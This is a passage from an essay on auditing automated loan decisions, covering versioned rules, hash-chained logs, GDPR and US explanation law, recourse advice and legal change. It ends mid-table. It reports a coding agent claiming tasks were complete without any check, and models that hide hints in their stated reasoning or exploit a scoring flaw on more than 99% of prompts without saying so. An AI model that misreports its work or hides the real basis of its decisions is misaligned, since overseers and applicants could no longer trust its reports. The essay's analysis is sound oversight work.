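Oswal and Cadeddu propose never overwriting a definition. Each change creates a new version with its own identifier, and every log entry points to the version that applied. Written rules take little storage. Learned weights take more, but a lender can't save space by storing only the difference in wording between two model updates, because that record would be useless.

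The pointer can be false, and a false version number in a permanent log looks exactly like a true one. In a companion paper, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, Oswal (2026) explains that to prevent this, the central server fills in the pointer from its own register and rejects any request in which the customer's software tries to supply it. The customer's software also sends a fingerprint of the data-sharing rules it applied, which the server compares with its own. At a lender, a similar comparison of decision rules would reveal a branch office still running version 12 on 11 March.

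A version has to cover everything that affects the outcome. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that editing a tool's description can change what an agent does without changing any code, and that their system does not yet collect this information when it authorises an action. Its log could therefore refer to the right definition even though the agent had changed. The software runs only in a few private pilots, and the two papers report no measured results, so they support the reasoning behind the design more than its performance.

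### A hash chain with three entries

Even with good versioning, an operator can edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small edit gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry before it:

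hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the hash function. The lender's log might contain these three entries, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 March: version 13 takes effect | 0000 | 4f2a |
| 2 | 12 March: Ms A refused under version 13 | 4f2a | 91c7 |
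| 3 | 2 April: version 14 takes effect | 91c7 | d03e |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to "refused under version 12". Anyone who recalculates its fingerprint gets, say, 5b88 instead of 91c7. The employee can also replace the stored fingerprint, but entry 3's fingerprint was calculated from 91c7, so it will no longer match. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with another entry also causes a mismatch.

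The employee could also recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards. The chain would be consistent but end in a different value from d03e. Only someone who had kept the old value outside the lender's control could notice. The same is true if the employee deletes the last entry. Oswal and Cadeddu's software adds a digital signature to each entry, but they acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could still rewrite and re-sign the history. Anyone with an earlier copy would have evidence of the rewrite. A lender should therefore send its latest fingerprint to an outside party, perhaps every day.

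A chain is also useful only if someone checks it. One of Oswal and Cadeddu's verification programs verified nothing for fifty days while its status showed it as ready.

Checking the chain cannot reveal an entry that the lender never wrote, or one that was false from the start. If the system had refused Ms A without logging the refusal, entries 1 and 3 would still form a valid chain. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a separate source. For example, if the postal system sent 4,000 decision letters while version 13 was in force and the log contains 3,990 decisions, ten decisions are missing from the log.

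### What working logs leave out

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, looked for gaps of this kind in 45 work sessions in which one developer at Intel used a coding agent between April and October 2026. The agent changed code in 893 stretches of work. They estimate that 23.4% of these ended without any check after the last change, with a margin from 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent also marked 322 tasks as complete after editing, and 186 of them (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the claim.

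A log that recorded only the agent's statements would show all 322 tasks as finished. The equivalent for a rule change is an entry that lists version 13 as having "passed testing" but includes no test results.

The agent also made 3,548 requests to edit files, and 40 of them (1.1%) never succeeded. Software that logs an edit when the agent requests it would list those 40 as done. Even one such entry could be serious at the lender. If an employee tried to withdraw version 13 and the withdrawal failed, a log of requests would show the rule as withdrawn while the system kept using it to refuse people. The log should record both the request and a confirmation from the live system.

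The estimates depend heavily on what counts as a check. The researchers' first classification counted 42.1% of the stretches as unchecked, but it missed some informal tests, such as an agent running the script it had just edited. The final classification counted 25.1% as unchecked, a figure the researchers then corrected for known errors. Their software detected whether a check had run but not whether it had passed, so the share of work with a successful check may be lower. The developer may also have tested some of the work by hand, outside the log. Because the developer was one of the researchers and judged the sample used to correct the figures, the study is stronger evidence that the gap exists than of its usual size.

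A hash-chained log can be small and quick to verify, which removes one excuse for not keeping one. A log of all 45 sessions took up 15.2 megabytes, a fifth of the size of the original transcripts, and a single laptop core verified it in 0.34 seconds. The log was this small partly because it left out all the content, so a lender would still have to store its inputs and rules elsewhere.

### Replaying a decision when the model varies

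Replay means running an old case again under the recorded version. A written rule gives the same answer every time, and so does a model with fixed weights if the software around it has not changed. Many language models are an exception because they generate text partly at random.

The word "replay" can hide this difference. Khan and Kumar K S report that their system replays deterministically, but they repeat only the processing of the log, which produces the same summary from the same entries. They do not run the coding agent again. Solozobov rates four kinds of system by how many of six groups of evidence they produce without extra tools. Systems with written rules produce five, those that mix rules and learned models produce three, a learned model with a human reviewer produces one, and teams of AI agents produce none. The ratings are one author's judgement, but the low score for agents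 is plausible because a decision spread over several varying models has no single step to repeat.

When a model can give different outputs for the same case, the stored output is the primary evidence, and reruns can only show how typical it was. If the lender reruns a case 100 times and gets 97 refusals, the original refusal was typical. If it gets 55, the applicant's result depended largely on chance. Reruns cannot show that the lender recorded the original output honestly, and they may be impossible after a few months if an outside supplier has retired the model.

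Lenders can reduce the problem by recording intermediate results. Suppose a language model extracts monthly income figures from an applicant's payslips, and a written rule is then used to count the falls in income. If the lender stores the monthly figures, anyone can repeat the count exactly, and an employee can check the extraction by comparing the figures with the payslips.

### Proving which rule applied without publishing it

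A lender may not want to publish its rules, because applicants could exploit them and competitors could copy them. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article, Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way for an authority to prove that it had fixed its rule beforehand while keeping the rule secret. The method starts with a cryptographic commitment:

c = H(r ‖ k)

Here r is the full text of the rule and k is a long random number that the lender keeps secret. The lender publishes c before using the rule. The published value reveals nothing useful about the rule, because nobody can test guesses without k. If a court later asks, the lender gives it r and k, and the court recalculates c. The lender cannot substitute a more lenient rule, because it would have to find another text with the same fingerprint.

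Kroll and colleagues combined this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender could prove to Ms A that her refusal followed from the committed rule and her own data, without showing her the rule.

The proof shows that the authority consistently applied a rule it had already fixed, which the article calls procedural regularity. It does not show that the rule was fair. If the lender had published a commitment to version 13 on 9 March, Ms A would have received a valid proof even though the rule applied to her was bad.

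The proof is worth less when rules change often. A system that can write a new rule every minute could write one aimed at a single applicant, commit to it and refuse the applicant a moment later. It could also commit to hundreds of rules in advance and pick one after seeing the application. To prevent this, the lender would have to publish a start time with each commitment, keep only one version in force at a time, and wait a set period, perhaps a week, before applying a new version. The lender could also commit to the amendment procedure, which should change far less often, and prove that each version had passed the required tests.

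These proofs are also hard to build. Oswal considered a similar proof to check how software had simplified sensitive data, but has not built it, because expressing operations on text in the required form takes a lot of computation and the system has to answer quickly. A lender that spends four days on an application has more time to produce a proof.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

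EU data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. It also lets people request deletion, with exceptions that include data needed for legal duties or legal claims. Deletion is awkward in a hash chain because removing an entry breaks the chain.

Oswal's design keeps most of the sensitive data out of the chain. It sorts the fields of a request into three tiers. Harmless fields go to the server unchanged. Fields that identify someone but matter to the decision go in reduced form, such as only the domain of an email address. The rest never leave the customer's software. In Oswal's test set, 8 of 19 fields never reach the server in their original form. The chain stores a fingerprint of the complete original data, so anyone who still has that data can prove it is what the system used.

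The lender could adopt a similar split. Its chain would hold times, version numbers, outcomes and fingerprints, while Ms A's income figures stayed in an ordinary database. The lender could delete the figures when it no longer needed them, and the chain would still verify. But nobody could then reconstruct her case, so the lender would have to consider possible complaints when setting the deletion date.

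A fingerprint of personal data is not necessarily anonymous. Six monthly incomes with 30 plausible values each give 729 million combinations, and a computer can try them until one matches the fingerprint. Oswal's formula does not include a secret random number. Adding one, as in a commitment, would prevent such guessing, and deleting the number along with the file would make the remaining fingerprint practically useless.

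Logs also collect personal data by accident. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records, almost all of them in messages the agent had written or commands it had run. Oswal describes a filter that was meant to strip identifying details from file locations but left "patient-record-778812" untouched. The fix was to drop the last part of every location instead of filtering it. A lender that stores everything a language model writes should expect applicants' details to turn up in places its deletion routine does not cover.

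Protected cases raise the same conflict, because they are useful only if the lender keeps them for years. If the lender adds Ms A's file to the test set, it can remove her name and change details that do not affect the result, but an unusual pattern of income might still identify her.

### Ms A's refusal

With these records, an employee who receives Ms A's question on 20 April can reconstruct the decision in five steps:

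1. The decision record for her application shows a refusal on 12 March under version 13, with no human action. It also contains the monthly incomes that the system used: €2,400 in September and October, €2,000 in November and December, and €1,700 in January and February.
2. The register of versions confirms that version 13 was in force on that date, and the employee retrieves it.
3. Her income fell in November and again in January. Version 13 refuses applicants with two falls in six months, so a rerun gives the recorded result.
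4. The employee runs the same figures through version 12, which sends her to a reviewer. The rule change therefore made the difference.
5. The change record names the system as the proposer, and shows which tests the rule passed and whether an employee approved it.

An auditor would add one more step and compare the log's fingerprints with a copy held outside the lender.

No record can show what a reviewer would have decided. The figures may also be wrong, and only Ms A or her employer can confirm them. The employee also cannot tell whether anyone chose to apply the new rule to applications that were already waiting on 10 March or the software just used whichever version was live, unless the change record covers those applications.

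The employee can now explain the refusal to her, and can repeat the fourth step for all 4,000 decisions made under version 13. This produces a list of everyone whom version 13 refused but version 12 would have sent to a reviewer, including people who never complained.

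## Explaining a decision after the rule has changed

When Ms A asks why the invented lender refused her, she could mean three things. She may want to know which facts and which rule led to her refusal. She may want to know why the lender had such a rule, given that in the test on past loans, 107 of the 130 borrowers the rule would have turned away had repaid. Or she may want to know why the lender changed its rules two days after she applied.

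With good records, a lender can explain the outcome and how the rule changed. To justify the rule, the lender also needs data on how people with falling incomes repay their loans. Even a complete explanation of the outcome can leave the applicant with no idea whether the rule made sense, yet most of the law on explanations requires little more than an explanation of the outcome.

### Automated refusals under the GDPR

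The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, deals with explanations in two places. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A person subject to a decision under the contract or consent exception can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

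A rule change can create these rights. Under version 12, a reviewer decided applications like Ms A's, so Article 22 did not apply as long as the reviewer did more than confirm the software's suggestion. Version 13 made the refusal automatic, so the lender needed one of the exceptions, probably the one for contracts, and Ms A could ask for the human review that the new rule had removed.

Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency instead of calculating their own. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman known as OQ a loan after the German agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

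The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA, which calculates the score, would have no duty to give one and the bank generally would not have the information.

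When a lender uses an agency's score, either company can change the rule. The agency may recalibrate its score in the same week that the lender raises its cut-off, so a full explanation of one refusal can require a version number from each.

In February 2025, the CJEU described what an explanation must contain, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would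 have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" matter most for a system that changes its own rules. The lender has to explain version 13 to Ms A, not version 14, because version 13 is the one it applied to her. The case did not involve a changed rule, so this is an inference, but it is hard to see how a court could read the words differently. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the explanation should let people check whether the data were accurate and the processing lawful, and Ms A could not check either from an explanation of version 14.

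Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that excluded access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected that kind of blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Companies still do not have to disclose the algorithm itself to customers, according to *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets*, a post by Covington lawyers on Inside Privacy.

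The authority can weigh the interests properly only if it receives the right version of the rule. If the lender had published a cryptographic commitment to version 13 before using it, the authority could check the text it received against that commitment.

Neither judgment requires a company to justify its rule to the applicant. The word "principles" might cover a rule's purpose, but the CJEU tied the explanation to how the company used the customer's data. However, under the GDPR's accountability principle, the lender must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law, and the regulation's recitals call for appropriate statistical procedures and measures against discriminatory effects. A regulator could therefore ask what evidence supported version 13, including for seasonal workers.

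### Changes still under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The group later welcomed the first compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, because the draft appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

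A later Council draft from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the right but clarifies the exception for contracts. Under the draft, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present Ms A could argue that automatic refusal was unnecessary because reviewers had decided the same kind of case under version 12, but the June wording would defeat that argument.

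The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl expects it to do in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 and the two judgments stand until the institutions agree and the new law applies.

### The AI Act and US credit law

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployers of certain high-risk systems, covering the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output, so an applicant whom a reviewer refused under version 12 could use it. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right, so Ms A would mostly rely on the GDPR.

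dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) lists the subjects of this year's amendments as AI literacy, conformity assessment, test environments and the duties for high-risk systems. The right to an explanation is not on that list. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so it probably has little force before then. Inside Privacy expects courts to draw on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment when they interpret it.

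In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. If one factor triggers an automatic refusal, as falling income did under version 13, the lender must name it.

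The same commentary limits how much the lender has to say. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. The lender must also disclose the true reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B, including its treatment of unintentional discrimination, but not to the duty to give reasons.

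| What the applicant can demand | Why this outcome | Why this rule | Why the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure applied and how it used their data | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | Nothing | Nothing |

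The empty last column weakens the GDPR's right to contest a decision. Ms A's best argument is that the lender applied a three-week experiment to an application it had received before the experiment began. She can make that argument only if she knows that the rule was new and that the lender later withdrew it.

### Advice that stops working

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way to explain a decision without describing the whole model. In simplified form, the software looks for the altered application x′ that solves

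minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ T

Here x is the real application, f is the scoring model, T is the cut-off for approval, and c measures how much the applicant would have to change. An answer might be "you would have been approved if your debts had been €2,000 lower".

People who are told what would have got them approved naturally take it as advice, even though it describes only the version that refused them. Suppose a hotel worker is refused a loan in February, and a reviewer tells him that he would have been approved with €1,000 less debt. He uses his savings to pay off that amount and applies again on 15 March. By then version 13 is in use, and it refuses him because his income has fallen twice since the summer. What the reviewer told him was true in February, but he has spent his savings and still has no loan.

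Old advice can also be too pessimistic. Version 13 requires that Ms A's income fell in no more than one of the last six months. Her income fell in November and January, so she would pass that test in June at the earliest. But if she applied on 20 April, version 14 would send her to a reviewer immediately. If she followed advice based on version 13, she would wait six weeks unnecessarily.

Retraining a model can also invalidate earlier advice to applicants, even when no written rule changes. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) updated models with data from a later period, data from a different place and corrected data, and found that each kind of update could have this effect. They also proved that advice that asks less of people is more likely to fail. The easiest change brings the applicant only just over the cut-off, where a slight shift in the model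 is enough to cause another refusal.

An invented example shows how the failure rate depends on the update. Suppose that retraining moves each applicant's score up or down at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lender can advise people to aim for a score m points above the old cut-off, and it may also raise the cut-off by r points. The chance that someone who follows the advice is refused is

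P = Φ((r − m) / 10)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Safety margin in the advice | Refused if the cut-off stays the same | Refused if the cut-off rises by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 93% |
| 10 points | 16% | 69% |
| 20 points | 2% | 31% |

If an applicant has to repay €100 of debt to gain one point, a 20-point margin means repaying another €2,000. The margin protects well against random variation, much less well against a deliberate tightening, and not at all against a rule like version 13, which refuses people whatever their score.

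The margin is also less dependable with complex models. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2022), Black, Wang and colleagues retrained neural networks with a different random starting point or with one training example removed. These small changes often reversed the result for someone who had followed the advice, and asking the person to make a larger change did not reliably prevent this. They got more consistent results by searching for inputs where the model's output was confident and stayed stable nearby.

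In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) look for advice to applicants that would still work under a range of possible later models. They proved an upper limit on how much more this can require of the applicant. But someone has to choose the range, and the lender's engineers would be unlikely to include a rule that nobody had thought of yet.

In *The Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Over Time* (2022), Ferrario and Loi propose adding earlier advice to the training data as examples of approvals, so that a retrained model is more likely to approve applicants who followed it. This moves some of the burden from applicants to the lender. It also trains the model to classify certain people as good borrowers before anyone has seen them repay.

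It would be simpler for the lender to promise that its advice will hold for, say, six months. Suppose 200 people return within that time and the new rules would refuse 30 of them. In the test on past loans, 23 of the 130 borrowers whom version 13 would have refused had defaulted. At that rate, about five of the 30 would default. The lender can estimate this cost in advance and is better able to bear it than the hotel worker. It can also add its outstanding advice to the protected cases, so that the admission test flags any rule change that would break a promise.

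None of the three laws requires a lender to do this. A lender should at least date its advice and say that the rules may change.

### How far to trust the stated reason

How well a decision can be explained depends on where its rule is stored. If the rule is written down, the stated reason can be identical to the actual cause, and a replay like the one of Ms A's application can confirm it. Confirming the reason gets harder when hundreds of written rules interact, but a computer can still repeat every step. In the eBay fraud detector described earlier, each written rule that matches multiplies the odds by a known amount, so an employee can report exactly how much that rule contributed.

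Learned weights contain no such sentence. Feature-attribution methods are meant to supply one by dividing a score among the inputs. SHAP, one of the best-known, starts from an average prediction and estimates how much each input moved the result away from it. If the average score is 640 and an applicant gets 560, SHAP might attribute −60 points to income, −35 to debts and +15 to years at the same address, which add up to the 80-point drop.

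How much of a decision is attributed to each factor depends on what the applicant is compared with. US guidance for lenders accepts more than one comparison. For example, lenders can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| | Applicant | Just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 20 | 45 | 35 |
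| Low debt | 30 | 50 | 52 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's largest shortfall is on income, where she is 25 points behind, against 20 on debt. Compared with everyone, her largest shortfall is on debt, where she is 22 points behind, against 15 on income. Both answers are acceptable, but they would lead her to do different things. If the lender raises its cut-off, the group that just passed changes, so the main reason it gives her could change even though her points have not.

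*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that different attribution methods also disagree with each other, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. A dishonest operator can exploit these methods too. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers built to discriminate by race on real cases but not on the artificial ones the methods use for probing, so the explanations pointed to harmless features. A regulator who receives only an attribution chart should therefore ask to run the model as well.

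Of these kinds of evidence, a language model's own account of its decision looks the most like a human explanation and is the least reliable. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the answer options in a prompt's sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A", but they justified it with arguments about the question and did not mention the pattern.

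Models trained to reason at length did somewhat better, but not well. Researchers at Anthropic gave them questions with and without a hint about the answer (Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another test, models learned to exploit a flaw in their scoring on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. These models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

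Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks too hard to solve without writing out the steps. Refusing a loan may not require those steps. A model can decide to refuse because of the applicant's postcode before it writes anything, and then write a sensible paragraph about income.

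Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that an explanation should be a record of the reasoning made as it occurs, not a summary written afterwards. The paper's system splits a decision into steps, such as retrieving evidence, classifying a case and checking it against rules, and stores the output of each. This makes it much easier to find where a mistake entered. However, a language model still writes the reasoning within each step, so that reasoning can still be false even if it is stored promptly. In a test on 11 appeals against refusals of medical treatment, the system decided 10 correctly, compared with six and five for two simpler agents. The test measured whether decisions were right and whether doubtful ones reached a person, but not whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

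A lender can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If a language model's explanation for a refusal is falling income, an employee can enter a steady income and run the case again, many times if the output varies. If 90 of 100 runs still end in refusal, falling income was not the main cause. The lender has to run this test on the version of the model that made the decision, preferably before sending the explanation.

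### Two replies to Ms A

An inadequate reply might read:

> Your application did not meet our lending criteria. Our automated system uses many factors, and the details are confidential. You are welcome to apply again under our current rules.

Every sentence may be true, but Ms A learns nothing she could check or dispute. The last sentence also obscures that the rules have changed in her favour.

An adequate reply need not be much more complicated. This one assumes that the change record gives fewer defaults as the reason for version 13, and wrongful refusals as the reason for withdrawing it:

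> Our software refused your application on 12 March without a member of staff looking at it. Your monthly income fell from €2,400 to €2,000 in November and to €1,700 in January. The software applied a rule that refused anyone whose income had fallen in two of the last six months. If your income had fallen only once, the rule would not have refused you. We introduced it on 10 March, after you applied, to reduce unpaid loans. We withdrew it on 2 April because it turned away people who could have repaid. A member of staff would have considered your case under the rules we used before and after this one. You can ask for that review now, and correct the figures or add anything you want us to know.

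The reply does not say that Ms A would have got the loan with one fall in income, because her application might still have failed under other rules. It also offers her a review without requiring a new application. Whether the lender should reopen such cases without being asked is a separate question.

The reply gives reasons for adopting and withdrawing the rule, which the law on explanations does not require. A lender's lawyers might want to delete those sentences because the sentences come close to admitting a mistake. But without them, Ms A could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to contest.

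### Gaming and secrecy

Lenders often object that people will use explanations to manipulate the system. This objection is strong in fraud detection. If a marketplace told a fraudster that it blocked a payment because the amount exceeded €500, the fraudster would try €499 next. The objection is weaker for rules based on facts that the lender verifies. An applicant who learns that steady income matters can look for steadier work, which also makes repayment more likely. The applicant could forge payslips instead, but the lender should already be checking for that.

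A model that relies on easily faked signals is more vulnerable to gaming when those signals are disclosed. If applicants can improve their scores by filling in a form at a different time of day, publishing that fact would make the signal useless. But the signal was always a poor basis for refusing someone, and the lender might struggle to defend it to a regulator.

Many explanations together can also expose a model that a lender wants to keep secret. Each counterfactual explanation reveals a point close to the line between approval and refusal, and *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) shows that an attacker can use such points to build an accurate copy of a model. A lender can reduce this risk by explaining only real applications and limiting how many hypothetical ones a person can try. Ms A needs one explanation of one refusal, which would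 reveal very little about the model to a competitor.

Both objections are much weaker once the lender has withdrawn the rule. Nobody can game version 13 now, and a competitor would gain little by copying a rule that the lender gave up after 23 days. Retired rules can still reveal something about the current ones, especially if a new version changes only a cut-off. In that case the lender can put its argument to the data protection authority, as the CJEU requires, instead of deciding alone to withhold the information from Ms A.

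## Keeping a system in line with law that changes

Unlike versions 13 and 14, a change in the law takes effect on a date the hypothetical lender does not choose. If parliament sets a new limit on lending, the lender has to know which cases the limit covers, including whether it applies to pending applications and past decisions.

### Which date decides

Suppose the law forbids loans whose repayments would take more than 40% of the borrower's income, and parliament lowers this limit to 35% from 1 June. A nurse applies on 20 May for a loan that would take 38% of her income, and the lender decides on 3 June. The new limit's start date alone does not settle her case. The lender may approve the loan if the new limit covers applications that arrive from 1 June, but must refuse it if the limit covers decisions made from that date.

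Suppose the law covers decisions, and the lender refuses her. On 1 July, parliament passes a retroactive amendment. It restores the 40% limit, with effect from 1 June, for everyone who applied before that date. Whether the lender had to refuse her now depends on when someone asks:

| Date of the question | Limit for her application | Refusal of 3 June |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 35% | the law required it |
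| 15 July | 40% | the law did not require it |

The lender needs both answers. The first shows that it followed the law at the time, and the second shows that it may have to reconsider her application. A register that stores only one limit per date would lose one of these answers. If an employee replaced 35% with 40%, a correct refusal would look like a mistake.

Bae (2026) explains in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that legal theorists distinguish between a rule that is in force and one that is applicable. A rule is in force while it belongs to the legal system, and it is applicable to a case if officials must use it in that case. A repealed rule can still be applicable to events that happened while it was in force.

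Legislatures often settle such questions in transitional provisions, which are easy to miss. Bae studied which Korean listed companies counted as small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that brings tax and other benefits. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The official consolidated version of the law still prints this provision after the main text, years after it expired, so software has to work out from the wording whether it still applies.

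Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its answers with 10,901 statements of status in companies' annual reports. Including the transitional provision raised the program's agreement with the statements for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. Applying the 2025 revenue limits to every year from 2015 to 2023 changed the size test's agreement by only half a percentage point. A developer who kept the revenue limits up to date but overlooked the transitional provision would have missed the change with the larger effect.

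Language models tend to make a different mistake, favouring newer law even when older law applies. Bae cites a benchmark of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments on which nine models showed a strong bias of this kind. Relying on the latest official document can cause the same problem. The US tax authority publishes the amounts for each tax year in the previous autumn, so a system that takes the newest document in December will use next year's figures.

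### Repeal and annulment

When the law removes a rule, an operator also has to decide what happens to the conclusions its system drew from that rule. Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in *Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part paper on the logic of legal change, distinguish repeal, which they call abrogation, from annulment. Repeal usually stops the rule from producing new effects but leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment can also undo the earlier effects. The terms vary between countries, and some repeals also undo some past effects.

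They first tried to represent annulment and repeal without using dates. Deleting a rule and recalculating everything suits annulment, but after a repeal it also removes conclusions that should stand. A lender that reran its old cases under today's rules would in effect treat every repeal as an annulment. If it never reopened stored results, it would keep conclusions that an annulment should have removed.

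The solution in Governatori and Rotolo's second part is to give each rule two times. In simplified notation:

rule(t, v) = the content of the rule for time t, according to the law as it stood at time v

The nurse's limit for 3 June is 35% under the law as it stood on 15 June and 40% under the law as it stood on 15 July. The retroactive amendment adds the second value without erasing the first. After a repeal, conclusions drawn under the earlier version of the law carry over into the later one. After an annulment, the logic blocks the annulled rule's conclusions and any others that depend on them.

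One of their abstract examples has the structure of the following banking case. A customer's income has fallen twice, she has another loan, and she has missed a payment. The bank's system applies four rules:

1. If a customer's income has fallen twice, label her high-risk.
2. If she is high-risk and has another loan, lower her credit limit.
3. If her credit limit has been lowered, refuse an overdraft.
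4. If she has missed a payment, refuse an overdraft.

| Stored conclusion | After repeal of rule 1 | After annulment of rule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | stays | goes |
| Lower credit limit | stays | goes |
| Refused overdraft | stays | stays, because rule 4 supports it independently |

The system can get the last column right only if it has stored the rules and earlier conclusions it used to reach each conclusion. A record that contained only "overdraft refused" would not be enough. If the bank had sent the high-risk label to a credit agency, it would also have to tell the agency about the annulment.

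Repeal can also require a system to keep old results together with the rule that produced them. In another of their examples, a 2006 rule classes anyone with an annual income below €5,000 as needy, and needy people may live in a council house for free. In 2007 the legislature repeals that rule, lowers the threshold to €3,000 and gives needy people medical aid. Someone with an income of €4,000 should arguably keep the house, but the old label should not also entitle them to medical aid. To make this distinction, the system has to store "needy under the 2006 rule" rather than just "needy".

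The two papers work through small examples and do not test the logic on a real body of law. Some operators may not need the full logic. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, partly revised the earlier view and found that, under some restrictions, simpler ways of editing a rule set can capture significant aspects of repeal and annulment.

### Rules written as code

Some governments write legal rules as programs, a practice known as rules as code. According to *The Legislative Recipe* (2021), New South Wales released its 2020 regulation on community gaming in a machine-readable form built on OpenFisca, an open-source platform for rules as code. The French tax administration has used Catala, a programming language that lawyers and computer scientists designed together, for parts of its tax law. Catala places each piece of code beside the legal text it implements,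 according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). So when parliament amends a section, a developer can find the code that has to change.

Writing a law as code can also expose mistakes in older software. Bae reports that a Catala version of family benefit rules matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca.

The method works best for calculations. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), which applies Catala to Dutch insolvency law, notes that tax law suits the method because tax rules contain fewer open-ended terms. For the vaguer insolvency rules, people wrote the Catala program and a language model supplied the inputs that require judgement. This keeps the logic fixed, but a wrong judgement by the model still leads to a wrong result.

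The meaning of an open-ended term can also shift while its wording stays the same. German insurers may reject a hospital's forecast that it will perform enough operations of a certain type if they have "justified substantial doubts". A program can count the operations but cannot encode this judgement. Bae found that, among hospital sites below the minimum number, the share still entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64% over the years studied.

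Language models can now write much of the code. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs. Software compared each program's results with human-written example returns, box by box, and sent faulty boxes back to the model for repair. The researchers then tested the programs on returns that other people had written. The table shows the share of 2025 returns that the programs got entirely right.

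| Model | Computes the return itself, with web search | Writes code in one attempt | Code after box-by-box repair | Code after ordinary debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
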